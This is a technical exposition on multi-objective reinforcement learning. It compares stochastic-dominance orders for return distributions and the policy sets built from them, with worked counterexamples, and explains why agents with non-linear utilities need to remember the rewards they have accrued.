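X CDF-dominates Y, strictly at (2, 2), where the joint CDF is 0 for X and 1/3 for Y. But the marginals are identical. Under both policies, the first score is 2 with probability 2/3 and the second is 2 with probability 1/3, so a user who adds up the scores gets 6 on average from either policy. A strict difference between the joint CDFs therefore does not guarantee a strictly higher expected utility, even for a multivariate risk-averse user. This contradicts the last theorem of Hayes and colleagues, in which ESR dominance implies a strictly higher expected utility.

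With the marginal condition, Röpke and colleagues prove two theorems.

By Theorem 3.1, if every strictly increasing utility function gives X a strictly higher expected utility than Y, then X distributionally dominates Y, for any number of objectives. The proof shows that if X did not dominate Y, some user would not strictly prefer X. If the joint CDF of X were higher than Y's at some v, a user who only wants to avoid ending at or below v on every objective would prefer Y. If no marginal distribution of X were strictly better, a user whose utility is a sum of one function per objective would be indifferent between X and Y.

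In the other direction, Theorem 3.2 shows that, for two objectives, if X distributionally dominates Y, then X has a strictly higher expected utility for every strictly increasing utility function with a non-positive cross derivative. This follows from the first of the two-objective formulas above. CDF dominance makes every term at least as good for X, and the strict difference in one marginal makes one of the single integrals strictly better.

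Theorem 3.1 implies that an agent that tests for distributional dominance never overlooks a policy that all users strictly prefer. Theorem 3.2 implies that any policy the agent discards is worse for every multivariate risk-averse user. However, neither theorem rules out that the agent discards a policy preferred by users who are not multivariate risk-averse.

### A dominated policy that many users prefer

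This happens, for example, when X gives (0.1, 1.1) or (1.1, 0.1) with equal probability, and Y gives (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability.

X distributionally dominates Y. On each objective, X gives 0.1 or 1.1 and Y gives 0 or 1, so both marginals of X are strictly better. X's joint CDF is also never higher than Y's. At a vector v, X's CDF is 1 if both entries of v are at least 1.1, and Y's is then 1 too. X's CDF is 0.5 if only one entry is at least 1.1 and the other is at least 0.1, and Y's is then at least 0.5. For every other v, X's CDF is 0.

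The utility function u(x) = x₁x₂ + 0.1(x₁ + x₂) is strictly increasing for non-negative scores. Both outcomes of X have a utility of 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.23, while the outcomes of Y have utilities of 0 and 1.2, which average 0.6. A user with this utility function is therefore much better off with the dominated policy, and so are several other users.

| Utility function | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
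|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two scores | **1.2** | 1 |
| Larger score | **1.1** | 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ + 0.1(x₁ + x₂) | 0.23 | **0.6** |
| Product | 0.11 | **0.5** |
| Smaller score | 0.1 | **0.5** |
| 1 if both scores are at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | **0.5** |

Survival dominance does not hold, because Y exceeds (0.5, 0.5) in both objectives half of the time and X never does. X therefore dominates Y in the CDF form of ESR dominance but not in the survival form.

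The example also works with other numbers. The 0.1 is a bonus that X adds to every score. With the product as the utility function, Y would still be better if the bonus were 0.36, since X's product would be 0.36 × 1.36, or about 0.49. X does worse because its two objectives never succeed together.

Röpke and colleagues give a similar example in their appendix, using the pair with identical marginals to show that strict CDF dominance does not guarantee a higher expected utility for every increasing function. With a smooth approximation of the product, X has an expected utility of about 8.55 and Y about 9.74. But X does not distributionally dominate Y in that pair, so it doesn't settle whether adding the marginal condition would provide the guarantee, whereas the example above shows that it would not.

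Theorem 3.2 does not cover users who value the product of the scores, the smaller score or a minimum on each objective, because their objectives are complementary. Yet Röpke and colleagues motivate their work with a patient who values the product, and a case study in their appendix adds a user who values the smaller score. The patient chooses between treatment A, which yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B, which always yields (0.45, 0.45). A does not CDF-dominate B, because A's result is at or below (0, 1) half of the time and B's never is. The agent therefore keeps B, which this patient prefers, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will keep the patient's best policy in other tasks.

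Distributional dominance does discard fewer policies than a comparison of means. Röpke and colleagues prove that if X distributionally dominates Y, X's mean return vector also Pareto-dominates Y's. In this example the means are (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), so an agent that compared only the means would also have discarded Y. The agent that learned both joint distributions had enough information to keep Y, but discarded it because it ranked the distributions by distributional dominance.

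Later work has not always kept the restriction. In the 2026 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Rodriguez-Soto first describes stochastic dominance as a higher or equal probability of exceeding any threshold in all components. This is survival dominance, but the formal definition that follows compares CDFs. Rodriguez-Soto then states that any user with a strictly increasing utility function would prefer the dominating policy. The cited proof, by Röpke and colleagues, covers only multivariate risk-averse users and two objectives, and it assumes the marginal condition, which Rodriguez-Soto's definition omits. This statement is in the background section, and the article's own contributions concern other questions, such as when an optimal policy exists.

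### How to test the full order

A ranking that holds for every increasing utility function requires the full order, which is difficult to check because there are so many upper sets. On a grid with m levels of one score and n of the other, CDF dominance requires at most mn − 1 comparisons. The full order requires (m + n)!/(m! n!) − 2, one for each upper set except the empty set and the whole grid.

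| Grid | Comparisons for CDF dominance | Comparisons for the full order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 6 × 6 | 35 | 922 |
| 10 × 10 | 99 | 184,754 |

Tarp and Østerdal prove that none of the comparisons for the full order is redundant, but we can test them all at once using a theorem Volker Strassen published in 1965. By this theorem, X is above Y in the full order exactly when we can pair their outcomes so that X's is never lower than Y's in any objective. The pairing, called a coupling, must preserve each policy's own distribution but need not describe real events.

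Hayes and colleagues invent a problem with five vaccines, each rated for safety and effectiveness. Vaccine 1 gives (2, 0) with probability 5%, (2, 1) with 5%, (3, 2) with 10% and (4, 2) with 80%. Vaccine 4 gives (1, 0) with probability 10%, (2, 1) with 40%, (3, 1) with 40% and (3, 2) with 10%.

| Share of cases | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 5% | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
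| 10% | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 40% | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 40% | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |

In every row, vaccine 1 is at least as good on both objectives, so every increasing utility function gives it at least as high a utility. Averaging over the rows gives the same result for expected utility, without any assumption about cross derivatives.

Similar couplings exist for every option that Hayes and colleagues' method should discard in this problem and in their other test problem, a choice between five lotteries. For example, vaccine 1 is also above vaccines 2 and 5. The full order would keep the same options as ESR dominance in both problems, so the confusion between the definitions did not affect their results, and their experiments could not have revealed it.

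Range and Østerdal treat finding a coupling as a transport problem. Outcomes that are more likely under X are suppliers, and outcomes that are more likely under Y are customers. A supplier may send probability only to customers that are no better than it is in any objective. If the suppliers can meet all the demand, X is above Y in the full order. Linear programming or a maximum-flow algorithm can check this.

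For two objectives, Range and Østerdal give two faster algorithms. One constructs the transfers in time proportional to the square of the number of grid points. The other only determines whether the transfers exist, in time proportional to the number of grid points. The test for two objectives therefore takes little computation, even on the 10 × 10 grid. For three or more objectives, solving the general transport problem still works but takes longer.

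If the transport fails, the share of probability that even the best plan leaves undelivered equals the largest amount by which Y's probability of landing in an upper set exceeds X's. This follows from the duality between flows and cuts. In the example with the dominated policy, half of Y's probability is at (1, 1), and no outcome of X is at least as good on both objectives. The undelivered share is 0.5, and the upper set is "both scores are at least 1", which Y reaches half of the time and X never reaches. If utility lies between 0 and 1, no user can lose more expected utility than the undelivered share by getting X instead of Y, so the loss here is at most 0.5. An agent could therefore ignore an undelivered share of, say, 0.01, which may be only sampling error.

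### Why the full order leaves more pairs unranked

If the full order ranks a pair of distributions, CDF dominance and survival dominance rank it the same way, but the reverse does not hold. The full order requires agreement between users who treat the objectives as substitutes and users who treat them as complements, so it cannot rank policies that differ only in how the objectives vary together. More generally, it never ranks two different distributions with the same mean return vector. If X is ranked above Y, the two can be coupled so that X's return is never lower than Y's in any objective. If their means are also equal, the coupled returns must be equal with probability one, so the distributions are the same.

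For some users, an improvement in the means can also be too small to make up for a change in dependence. In the example with the dominated policy, X has a higher mean on both objectives, but the full order still does not rank X and Y. A user who needs at least 1 on both objectives is better off with Y unless the bonus on each of X's scores is at least 1, ten times the actual bonus. With a bonus of 1, X's worst outcome is (1, 2) or (2, 1), and either is at least as good as (1, 1).

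Some pairs of policies remain unranked under all three orders. A policy with a 1% chance of returning (0, 0) cannot dominate one that always returns (1, 1), however good its other outcomes are. A user might insist on at least 1 for each objective, and assuming only that utility is increasing does not rule this out.

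## Which policies to offer the user

None of these orders ranks every pair of policies, so an agent that discards only dominated policies usually ends up with several. A good set contains a best policy for every admissible user, meaning every utility function that the designer considers possible, and little else. If a policy is missing, some users lose utility. If the set includes policies that nobody wants, the agent wastes computation and the user may have more options to read through. (With a finite list of policies, as in the examples below, every user has a best one.)

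### The undominated set and coverage sets

The undominated set contains every policy that is best for at least one admissible user. Under SER, a policy π belongs to it if some admissible utility function u satisfies

u(V_π) ≥ u(V_π′) for every other policy π′,

where V_π is the mean return vector of π. Under ESR, the condition is E[u(G_π)] ≥ E[u(G_π′)].

The undominated set can contain more policies than the users need. Suppose three treatments always give (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and all users have linear utility. With equal weights, each treatment is worth 1, so (1, 1) is in the undominated set. With any other weights, either (2, 0) or (0, 2) is strictly better than (1, 1), so the clinic can drop (1, 1) without making any user worse off. Roijers and colleagues call a subset of the undominated set a coverage set if it still contains a best policy for every admissible user.

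Which policies to offer depends on which utility functions users might have. Rodriguez-Soto defines the undominated set without restricting the utility function. Read literally, that definition admits every policy, because a constant utility function makes them all equally good. The undominated set is the Pareto front if users apply strictly increasing functions to the mean return vectors, and the convex hull if their utility is linear. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts an axiomatic approach, which assumes that the Pareto front is the answer, with a utility-based approach, which starts from what the designer knows about the users. The Pareto front can become too large to learn, so it helps to rule out some utility functions before learning.

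Some users have no utility function. Rodriguez-Soto's example is a lexicographic order, where the second objective matters only for breaking ties in the first. This causes no difficulty with a finite set of policies, because a large enough weight on the first objective has the same effect. A patient who always puts efficacy first prefers a mean of (8, 2) to (7.9, 9), and so does a user with a weight of 0.99 on efficacy, who values them at 7.94 and 7.911. The convex hull therefore contains a best policy for this patient.

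Under SER, the set of policies to offer can also change with the mix of starting states, as Roijers and colleagues point out. Suppose patients arrive in state A or state B, and in either state the doctor can choose a result of (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1, 1). If all patients arrive in A, the policy of choosing (1, 1) is on the Pareto front. If half arrive in each state, the doctor can choose (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B, for a mean of (2, 2), which dominates choosing (1, 1) for everyone. Under ESR, a user whose utility is the smaller of the two scores gets 1 from (1, 1) and 0 from the other results, so prefers (1, 1) in both states whatever the mix.

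### Three sets based on return distributions

Researchers define the next three sets by what they exclude.

- The **ESR set** of Hayes and colleagues contains the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates.
- The **distributional undominated set (DUS)** of Röpke and colleagues contains the policies that no other policy distributionally dominates.
- Their **convex distributional undominated set (CDUS)** contains the policies that no mixture of policies distributionally dominates. A mixture picks one policy at random before the run, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end.

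The ESR set and the DUS differ only when policies have the same marginal distributions. For example, the policy that yields (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability CDF-dominates the one that yields (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal probability. If we use the CDF form of ESR dominance, the ESR set therefore contains only the first policy, while the DUS contains both because their marginals are the same. A user whose utility is the product of the scores gets an expected utility of 0 from the first policy and 0.5 from the second, which the ESR set leaves out.

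### A bandit with five arms

Hayes and colleagues compare the ESR set with the Pareto front on a bandit, a single-step task in which the agent picks one of several actions, called arms. Each arm has two possible results.

| Arm | Results and probabilities | Mean return vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) with 0.4, (5, 4) with 0.6 | (3.0, 2.8) |
| 2 | (1, 0) with 0.85, (3, 2) with 0.15 | (1.3, 0.3) |
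| 3 | (2, 0) with 0.75, (4, 2) with 0.25 | (2.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | (0, 1) with 0.8, (1, 2) with 0.2 | (0.2, 1.2) |
| 5 | (2, 0) with 0.7, (4, 5) with 0.3 | (2.6, 1.5) |

Arm 1 has the highest mean on both objectives, so it is the only arm on the Pareto front. The ESR set contains both arm 1 and arm 5 because neither dominates the other. The probability of a return at or below (0, 1) is 0.4 for arm 1 and zero for arm 5, while the probability of a return at or below (2, 0) is zero for arm 1 and 0.7 for arm 5. The ESR set excludes the other three arms because arm 5 dominates arms 2 and 3, and arm 1 dominates arm 4.

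A user who needs at least 2 on the first objective should choose arm 5, which always provides it, whereas arm 1 provides it only 60% of the time. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the same user would be indifferent because both arms have a mean above 2 on that objective. Arm 5 is also the only arm that can satisfy a user who needs 5 on the second objective.

Many other users are better off with arm 1. Its expected product is 12, against 6 for arm 5, its expected smaller score is 2.4 against 1.2, and its expected larger score is 3.4 against 2.9. Arm 5 therefore matters mainly to users with strict requirements, but they can lose a lot without it. The transport test from the previous section bounds this loss. Arm 1's good result, (5, 4), is at least as good as (2, 0), but its bad result, (0, 1), is not at least as good as either result of arm 5, so the undelivered share is 0.4. If utility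 lies between 0 and 1, no user offered only arm 1 can lose more than 0.4 from not having arm 5, and the user who needs 2 on the first objective loses exactly that.

Hayes and colleagues call both arms "ESR dominant", although neither dominates the other. This wording causes a problem in their separate definitions of an undominated set and a coverage set for ESR. Read literally, those formulas require a policy to dominate all the others, and the utility function they mention has no effect on the condition, so both sets would be empty in the bandit. Rodriguez-Soto's description of the DUS as the set of all stochastically dominant policies has the same flaw. The ESR set avoids it because its definition only requires that no other policy dominates a policy in the set. We can repair the definitions of the undominated set and the coverage set by comparing expected utilities, as in the ESR condition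 above.

### Policies that nobody would choose

According to Hayes and colleagues, the ESR set contains no excess policies. But if two policies have identical return distributions, neither strictly dominates the other, so both remain in the set. The set can also contain excess policies when no two distributions are identical. Suppose three policies give the same score on the second objective and differ only on the first.

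- P always gives 2.
- Q gives 0 or 10 with equal probability.
- R gives 0, 1 or 9 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Probability of a first score at or below | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Q** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **R** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Half P, half Q** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

P does not dominate R, because P is more likely to end at or below 2. Q does not dominate R, because Q is more likely to end at 0. The ESR set and the DUS therefore contain all three policies. But no number in the bottom row is higher than the one above it in R's row, so the equal mixture of P and Q dominates R. For every increasing utility function u,

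½E[u(P)] + ½E[u(Q)] ≥ E[u(R)].

The average of two numbers can't be higher than both of them, so at least one of P and Q is at least as good as R. If u is strictly increasing, at least one is strictly better than R. Which one is better depends on the user. Someone who needs at least 1 gets it with probability 1 from P, 0.7 from R and 0.5 from Q. Someone who needs at least 9 gets it with probability 0.5 from Q, 0.2 from R and never from P.

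The mixture is only a step in the proof, so the clinic doesn't have to pick treatments at random. Once users know what they want, they choose either P or Q. Any share of P from 40% to 60% works here, so the weights don't have to be equal.

Röpke and colleagues trace this result to a 1974 paper by Fishburn on a single objective and extend it to two objectives. If a mixture distributionally dominates a policy, every multivariate risk-averse user strictly prefers some policy in the mixture to the dominated one. In the example above, the second score is constant, so the result holds for every strictly increasing utility function.

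Few further policies can be removed without making some user worse off. If no mixture of the other policies has a joint CDF that is at least as low everywhere as a given policy's, then that policy is the only best choice for some multivariate risk-averse user. This follows from the minimax theorem. In the corresponding game, one player picks a mixture and the other tries to pick a vector v where the mixture's CDF is higher than the policy's. If such a v exists for every mixture, the second player can pick v at random from a single distribution under which every mixture's CDF is higher than the policy's on average. That distribution defines the user's utility function: the user loses utility in proportion to the total probability of the vectors v that are at least as high as the return in every objective. In the example, P is the only best choice for a user who wants to avoid a score of 0,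 and Q is the only best choice for a user who needs 10. The CDUS can still contain policies that are never the only best choice, such as duplicates.

For users who are not multivariate risk-averse, we could instead discard a policy only if a mixture dominates it in the full stochastic order. Apart from ties, this leaves exactly the policies that are optimal for some user with increasing utility. Neither Hayes and colleagues nor Röpke and colleagues use this set, but the transport test still works. The test is linear in the mixture's probabilities, so linear programming can find the weights and the transfers together.

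### How the sets are related

Four inclusions hold for any list of policies.

1. The Pareto front lies inside the DUS, because distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance of the means.
2. The CDUS lies inside the DUS, because a single policy counts as a mixture with all its weight on one option.
3. The convex hull lies inside the Pareto front, for the same reason.
4. The convex hull lies inside the CDUS. If a mixture distributionally dominates a policy, the average of the means in the mixture Pareto-dominates the policy's mean, so the policy is not on the hull.

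Neither the Pareto front nor the CDUS has to contain the other. Arm 5 of the bandit is in the CDUS but not on the front. An example from the appendix of Röpke and colleagues shows the reverse. Policy J always gives (1, 5), K always gives (5, 1), and L gives (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability. Their means are (1, 5), (5, 1) and (2, 2), so all three are on the front. But the equal mixture of J and K dominates L, so L is not in the CDUS.

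| Policies | Convex hull | Pareto front | ESR set | DUS | CDUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit | 1 | 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| P, Q and R | Q | Q | P, Q, R | P, Q, R | P, Q |
| J, K and L | J, K | J, K, L | J, K, L | J, K, L | J, K |

The two sets differ because mixing has different effects under the two criteria. Under ESR, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its policies, so it never exceeds the best of them. If a mixture beats L, then J or K is at least as good as L. Under SER, a mixture can be better than every policy in it. For example, a user who applies the smaller-score function to the mean return vectors values J and K at 1 each, L at 2, and the equal mixture of J and K at 3, because its mean is (3, 3). This user doesn't need L if the mixture is available. Otherwise, L is the best option, but the CDUS does not contain it.

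Röpke and colleagues report that the CDUS contained the whole Pareto front in all their experiments. They leave open which conditions guarantee this.

### Which users each set covers

Another set comes from the algorithm Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning. *UC-MOA* (2025), which applies the idea to language models that adapt to different users, describes this set as the policies that no other policy stochastically dominates. It also reports that the set contains every policy that maximises some strictly increasing utility function. That is true if dominance means the full stochastic order but false if it means CDF dominance, as the example of a dominated policy in the previous section shows.

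The table lists the users for whom each set is sure to contain a best policy from a finite list. The results for multivariate risk-averse users are for two objectives.

| Set | Under SER | Under ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Linear utility | Linear utility |
| Pareto front | Every strictly increasing utility | Linear utility |
| ESR set | Every strictly increasing utility | Multivariate risk-averse users |
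| DUS | Every strictly increasing utility | Multivariate risk-averse users |
| CDUS | Linear utility | Multivariate risk-averse users |
| Policies undominated in the full order | Every strictly increasing utility | Every strictly increasing utility |

The ESR set can omit a policy on the Pareto front, but only if it contains another with the same mean return vector, so no user loses anything under SER. Under ESR, the Pareto front lacks the best policy for the bandit user who needs 2 on the first objective, even though this user is multivariate risk-averse. The example of a dominated policy showed that the ESR set, the DUS and the CDUS can all lack the best policy under ESR for users who value the product of the two scores or the smaller score.

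These failures are possible but not inevitable. In a case study, Röpke and colleagues examined which policies two users would choose under ESR from those their algorithm had found in a sample task. The user who values the product could get an expected utility of 34.87 from the Pareto front and 49.59 from the DUS, a gain of 42%. The user who values the smaller score could get 5.37 and 6.49, a gain of 21%. The same policy was best for both users, and its mean was Pareto-dominated. These gains come from a single task, so they don't show how much users would typically gain. Theorem 3.2 does not cover either user, and the agent may have discarded an even better policy.

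For a designer who doesn't know which criterion users will apply, the DUS is safer than the CDUS because it also contains the Pareto front. If ESR clearly applies and the objectives are substitutes, the CDUS omits policies like R without leaving any user worse off. If some users may need success on both objectives at once, only the full order guarantees that they will find their best policy.

### Choosing among distributions

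If users can write down their utility functions, a long list of policies is no burden, because a program can calculate the expected utility of each policy and return the one with the highest. In decision support, however, a person has to look at the options. Ten policies with two objectives have 20 mean scores, which fit in one scatter plot. If the returns lie on a 10 × 10 grid, each policy's joint return distribution has 99 free probabilities, so the ten policies have 990.

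Researchers noticed this difficulty long before they studied it in reinforcement learning. *Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainty* describes users who must analyse several outcomes in each of several possible states of nature, and notes that very few interactive methods could handle such problems. Shavazipour, López-Ibáñez and Miettinen (2021), in *Visualizations for decision support in scenario-based multiobjective optimization*, still found no suitable way to show how each decision performs on every objective in every scenario, and proposed their own tools. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, review methods for exploring sets of solutions, including their uncertainty, and find these methods scattered across fields.

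One compromise is to show the spread of each objective. *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) proposes a tool for policymakers who must choose between public health measures. At each decision, the tool finds the best policy for each of several weightings of two costs. It then simulates each policy and shows a band of likely costs, which reveals risks that an average hides. But if the tool draws a separate band for each cost, policymakers still can't see whether both costs tend to be high at the same time.

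Another option is to show the user a few typical runs of each policy. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ask users to compare two policies at a time. They argue that showing single runs would be misleading, because a policy that produces good and bad runs at random could look better or worse than one that is always mediocre. They therefore represent each policy by a small set of weighted runs. In their example, one route to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. With k objectives, k + 1 weighted runs are always enough to reproduce a policy's mean return vector exactly.

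Shao and colleagues assume linear utility, for which only the mean matters. The road takes 54 minutes on average, so a traveller who only wants a short average journey should take it, while one who would miss a flight after a long delay should take the subway. The display contains the whole distribution here, so both travellers can choose well, but in general it doesn't. For the doctor's policy of switching non-responders, for example, the method may show up to three runs, and both displays below have the correct mean of (5, 3.2).

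| | (8, 5) | (8, 2) | (2, 5) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First display** | – | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Second display** | 40% | 10% | – | 50% |
| **Actual distribution** | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

For a patient who needs at least 5 on both objectives, the treatment works 10% of the time, but the patient would conclude from the first display that it never works and from the second that it works 40% of the time.

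A designer can correct this by matching more than the means. If every possible utility function is a weighted sum of K known functions, K + 1 runs are enough to reproduce the expected values of all K functions, by Carathéodory's theorem, which Shao and colleagues start from. Quadratic utility functions of two scores need at most six runs per policy. If the user has minimum requirements, it is simpler to ask for them and show the probability that each policy meets them.

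Even complete return distributions may leave out something the user cares about. Mone and colleagues give the example of two submarines that collect similar treasure by different routes, and propose a way to find such cases automatically. They record 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network turns each run's states and actions into a list of numbers that describes the behaviour. The program then flags pairs of policies that are close together on the Pareto front but behave very differently, and a person has to decide whether the difference matters. In their experiments, they average the descriptions of a policy's runs, so the result may not distinguish a submarine that goes left or right at random from one that goes straight ahead. Their tests on grid worlds and simulated control tasks show that the method can find differences in behaviour, but don't show whether it helps people choose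 better.

A designer can also shorten the menu while limiting how much any user loses. For utilities between 0 and 1, the most any user can lose when the designer removes a policy equals the smallest undelivered share that any mixture of the remaining policies achieves in the transport test. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.01 per removal can remove policies one at a time, as long as each removal's maximum loss is below that limit. These losses can add up, so after ten removals some user might be worse off by as much as 0.1.

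## What an optimal policy must remember, and whether one exists

The policies considered so far choose each action based only on the current state. When the user's utility is non-linear, the best policy may not be among them, because the best next action can depend on the rewards already received during the run.

Vamplew and Foale illustrate this with a two-step task. In the first step, the agent earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever it does. Either way it reaches the same state, where it chooses between a second reward of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4). Utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose the opposite one and always end with (4, 4), which has a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state gets the same reward again half of the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which has a utility of 0, so its ESR is 2. Choosing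 at random doesn't help, because if the agent chooses (0, 4) with probability p, its ESR is 0.5 × 4p + 0.5 × 4(1 − p) = 2 for every p.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions. An agent can therefore work out the last step first and then go backwards. This works because the accrued reward is a constant by the time the agent has to act. If c is the accrued reward and G is what the rest of the run adds to the total, then E[c + G] = c + E[G]. The policy that maximises E[G] is the best one whatever c is.

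A non-linear utility function doesn't split up in this way. As Hayes and colleagues write, in general

max E[u(c + G)] ≠ u(c) + max E[u(G)].

In the two-step task, the left-hand side is 4 after either first reward, but the right-hand side is 0 because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 0 on their own.

The agent needs a memory only if the best action changes with c, which this inequality doesn't prove. Such a change can happen even with a single objective. Suppose a user's utility is the square root of the total reward, and the agent chooses between a certain 4 and a coin flip between 0 and 9. With nothing accrued, the certain reward is better, because its expected utility is √4 = 2 and the flip's is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. With 16 accrued, the flip is better, because its expected utility is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5 and the certain reward's is √20 ≈ 4.47.

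### Which utility functions need no memory

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* answers this question for one objective, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Dynamic programming, the method of working backwards from the last step, can optimise only two kinds of continuous score without added memory. One is the mean return. The other is the exponential utility,

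(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

which is risk-seeking for positive λ and risk-averse for negative λ. (Scores that rank all return distributions in the same way as one of these count as the same.)

The proof starts from two properties that such a score must have. It must satisfy the independence axiom, which reduces the candidates to expected utilities, and adding the same constant to two returns must not reverse their ranking. The square root lacks the second property, as the example shows. The exponential has it because exp(λ(c + G)) = exp(λc) × exp(λG), so the accrued reward c multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number.

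The theorem also covers agents that store a whole return distribution for every state. Such an agent can calculate the expected square root of any policy's return, but it can't in general find the best policy by working backwards unless it also knows the accrued reward. With discounting, even an agent with an exponential utility must at least know how many steps have passed, because later rewards count for less and the exponent has to change from step to step.

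We can extend the argument to several objectives. The accrued reward never affects the ranking only if

u(c + g) = a(c)u(g) + b(c)

for all vectors c and g, with a(c) positive. Apart from constants and scaling, the continuous solutions are weighted sums and exponentials of weighted sums. In both cases, the designer could have combined the objectives into one reward with fixed weights. Every other continuous utility function, including the product and the smaller score, therefore requires memory in at least some tasks.

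### Adding the accrued reward to the state

The remedy is to let the agent observe the augmented state (s, c), where c is the discounted sum of the rewards received so far. Let Wₜ(s, c) be the highest expected utility of the whole run's return that the agent can still achieve at step t. When the run ends, this is simply u(c). Before that,

Wₜ(s, c) = max E[Wₜ₊₁(s′, c + γᵗr)].

This is a Bellman equation again, in which the agent's only reward is u(c), received at the end of the run. In the two-step task, the value after a first reward of (4, 0) is the larger of u(8, 0) = 0 and u(4, 4) = 4. The value after (0, 4) is also 4, so the value at the start is 4.

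With discounting, the agent also needs the step number t, because γᵗ appears in the equation. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, avoid this by rescaling the accrued reward. Their version, the "stock", divides by γ after every step:

new stock = (old stock + r)/γ.

The stock and the remaining return are then always on the same scale, so the agent doesn't need to keep track of time. This works only if multiplying all returns by γ never changes the user's ranking of policies. The product meets this condition because it shrinks by a factor of γ² for every policy. A utility that requires a comfort of at least 3 does not, because discounting can push a return below 3. Without discounting, the condition always holds, and Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method can then optimise any expected utility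 in tasks of limited length.

The disadvantage is that there can be very many augmented states. Suppose one objective pays 0 or 1 at each of 30 steps. Without discounting, there are 31 possible totals, but with γ = 0.9 every sequence of rewards has a different total, so there are 2³⁰, or about a billion. Agents in larger tasks therefore have to approximate.

Sometimes the state contains all the information the policy needs. If a doctor starts every patient on the strong drug, a responding patient has always earned (4, 1) and a non-responding one (1, 1), so the doctor needs no further record. Vamplew and Foale mention two exceptions: tasks that give a reward only at the end, and tasks whose environment is deterministic. The second exception is too broad, because an agent may visit the same state more than once. Suppose an agent in a deterministic environment acts twice in one state, choosing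 between (4, 0) and (0, 4) each time, again with the smaller total as its utility. A policy that always takes the same action scores 0, and one that tosses a coin on each visit scores 2 on average, but an agent that remembers its first choice can switch actions and score 4.

### Rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state has to keep observing rewards even if its policy is fixed, because it needs to know how much reward it has accrued. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that has finished learning no longer needs rewards, provided that its environment doesn't change.

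Rewards remain available after training in a video game, a simulator or an online trading system, but they can be expensive to measure in the physical world. Engineers who train robots to fold clothes, open doors or handle fluids may measure success with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors or accelerometers, and every robot would then need those sensors. A robot trained in simulation may get its rewards from the simulator's internal variables, which nobody can measure in reality. A clinic would have to keep asking patients to score their comfort every month, long after the trial that produced the policy.

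Vamplew and Foale suggest substituting a reward model that predicts the reward of each transition. The designer can train it on the true rewards seen during learning, which is easier than inferring a reward function from people's preferences. But the model predicts the average reward, which for the first step of the two-step task is (2, 2), a reward that never actually occurs. An agent trained on true rewards has never encountered an accrued reward of (2, 2), and no choice it makes from there can have an ESR above 2.

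Whether the agent can observe its true rewards can also change which policy is best. Suppose that at the start the agent can choose a safe route that always ends with (3, 3), which is worth 3. The risky route is worth 4 if the agent will observe its rewards and only 2 if it won't, so it should take the risky route in the first case and the safe one in the second.

Vamplew and Foale conclude that if rewards won't be available after deployment, the designer should train the agent on the model's rewards instead of the true ones. This works in their example, because the predicted totals on the risky route are (2, 6) or (6, 2), each worth 2. But taken literally, the advice can fail. Suppose the second step of the risky route also offers a reward of (2, 2). The predicted total is then (4, 4), so the agent expects a utility of 4 and takes the risky route. Its actual total is (6, 2) or (2, 6), each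 worth 2, so it would have done better on the safe route.

Averaging the rewards before applying the utility function is a mistake for ESR. It can be appropriate for SER, and Vamplew and Foale cite their own earlier work that builds the augmented state from expected rewards for SER. For ESR, the designer should use predicted rewards only in what the agent observes, so that it learns to act without seeing the true ones. The agent's utility should be calculated from the true rewards, which are still available during training.

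### When randomising helps

In the hospital-bed example, tossing a coin raised SER from 0 to 0.25 and left ESR at 0. Kim and colleagues give a similar example in which utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two returns. Two of the three actions each have a utility of log 9, for example with returns of (9, 1) and (1, 9). Choosing each with equal probability raises SER to log 25, the highest possible value in the task, but leaves ESR at log 9. The best policy under ESR always takes the third action.

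In the task of Vamplew and Foale, we can compare randomising with remembering. The table shows four ways to choose the second reward.

| Second reward | Return vectors | Mean return vector | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0, 4) | (4, 4) or (0, 8) | (2, 6) | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss | (8, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 8) | (4, 4) | **4** | 2 |
| Opposite of the first | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | **4** | **4** |
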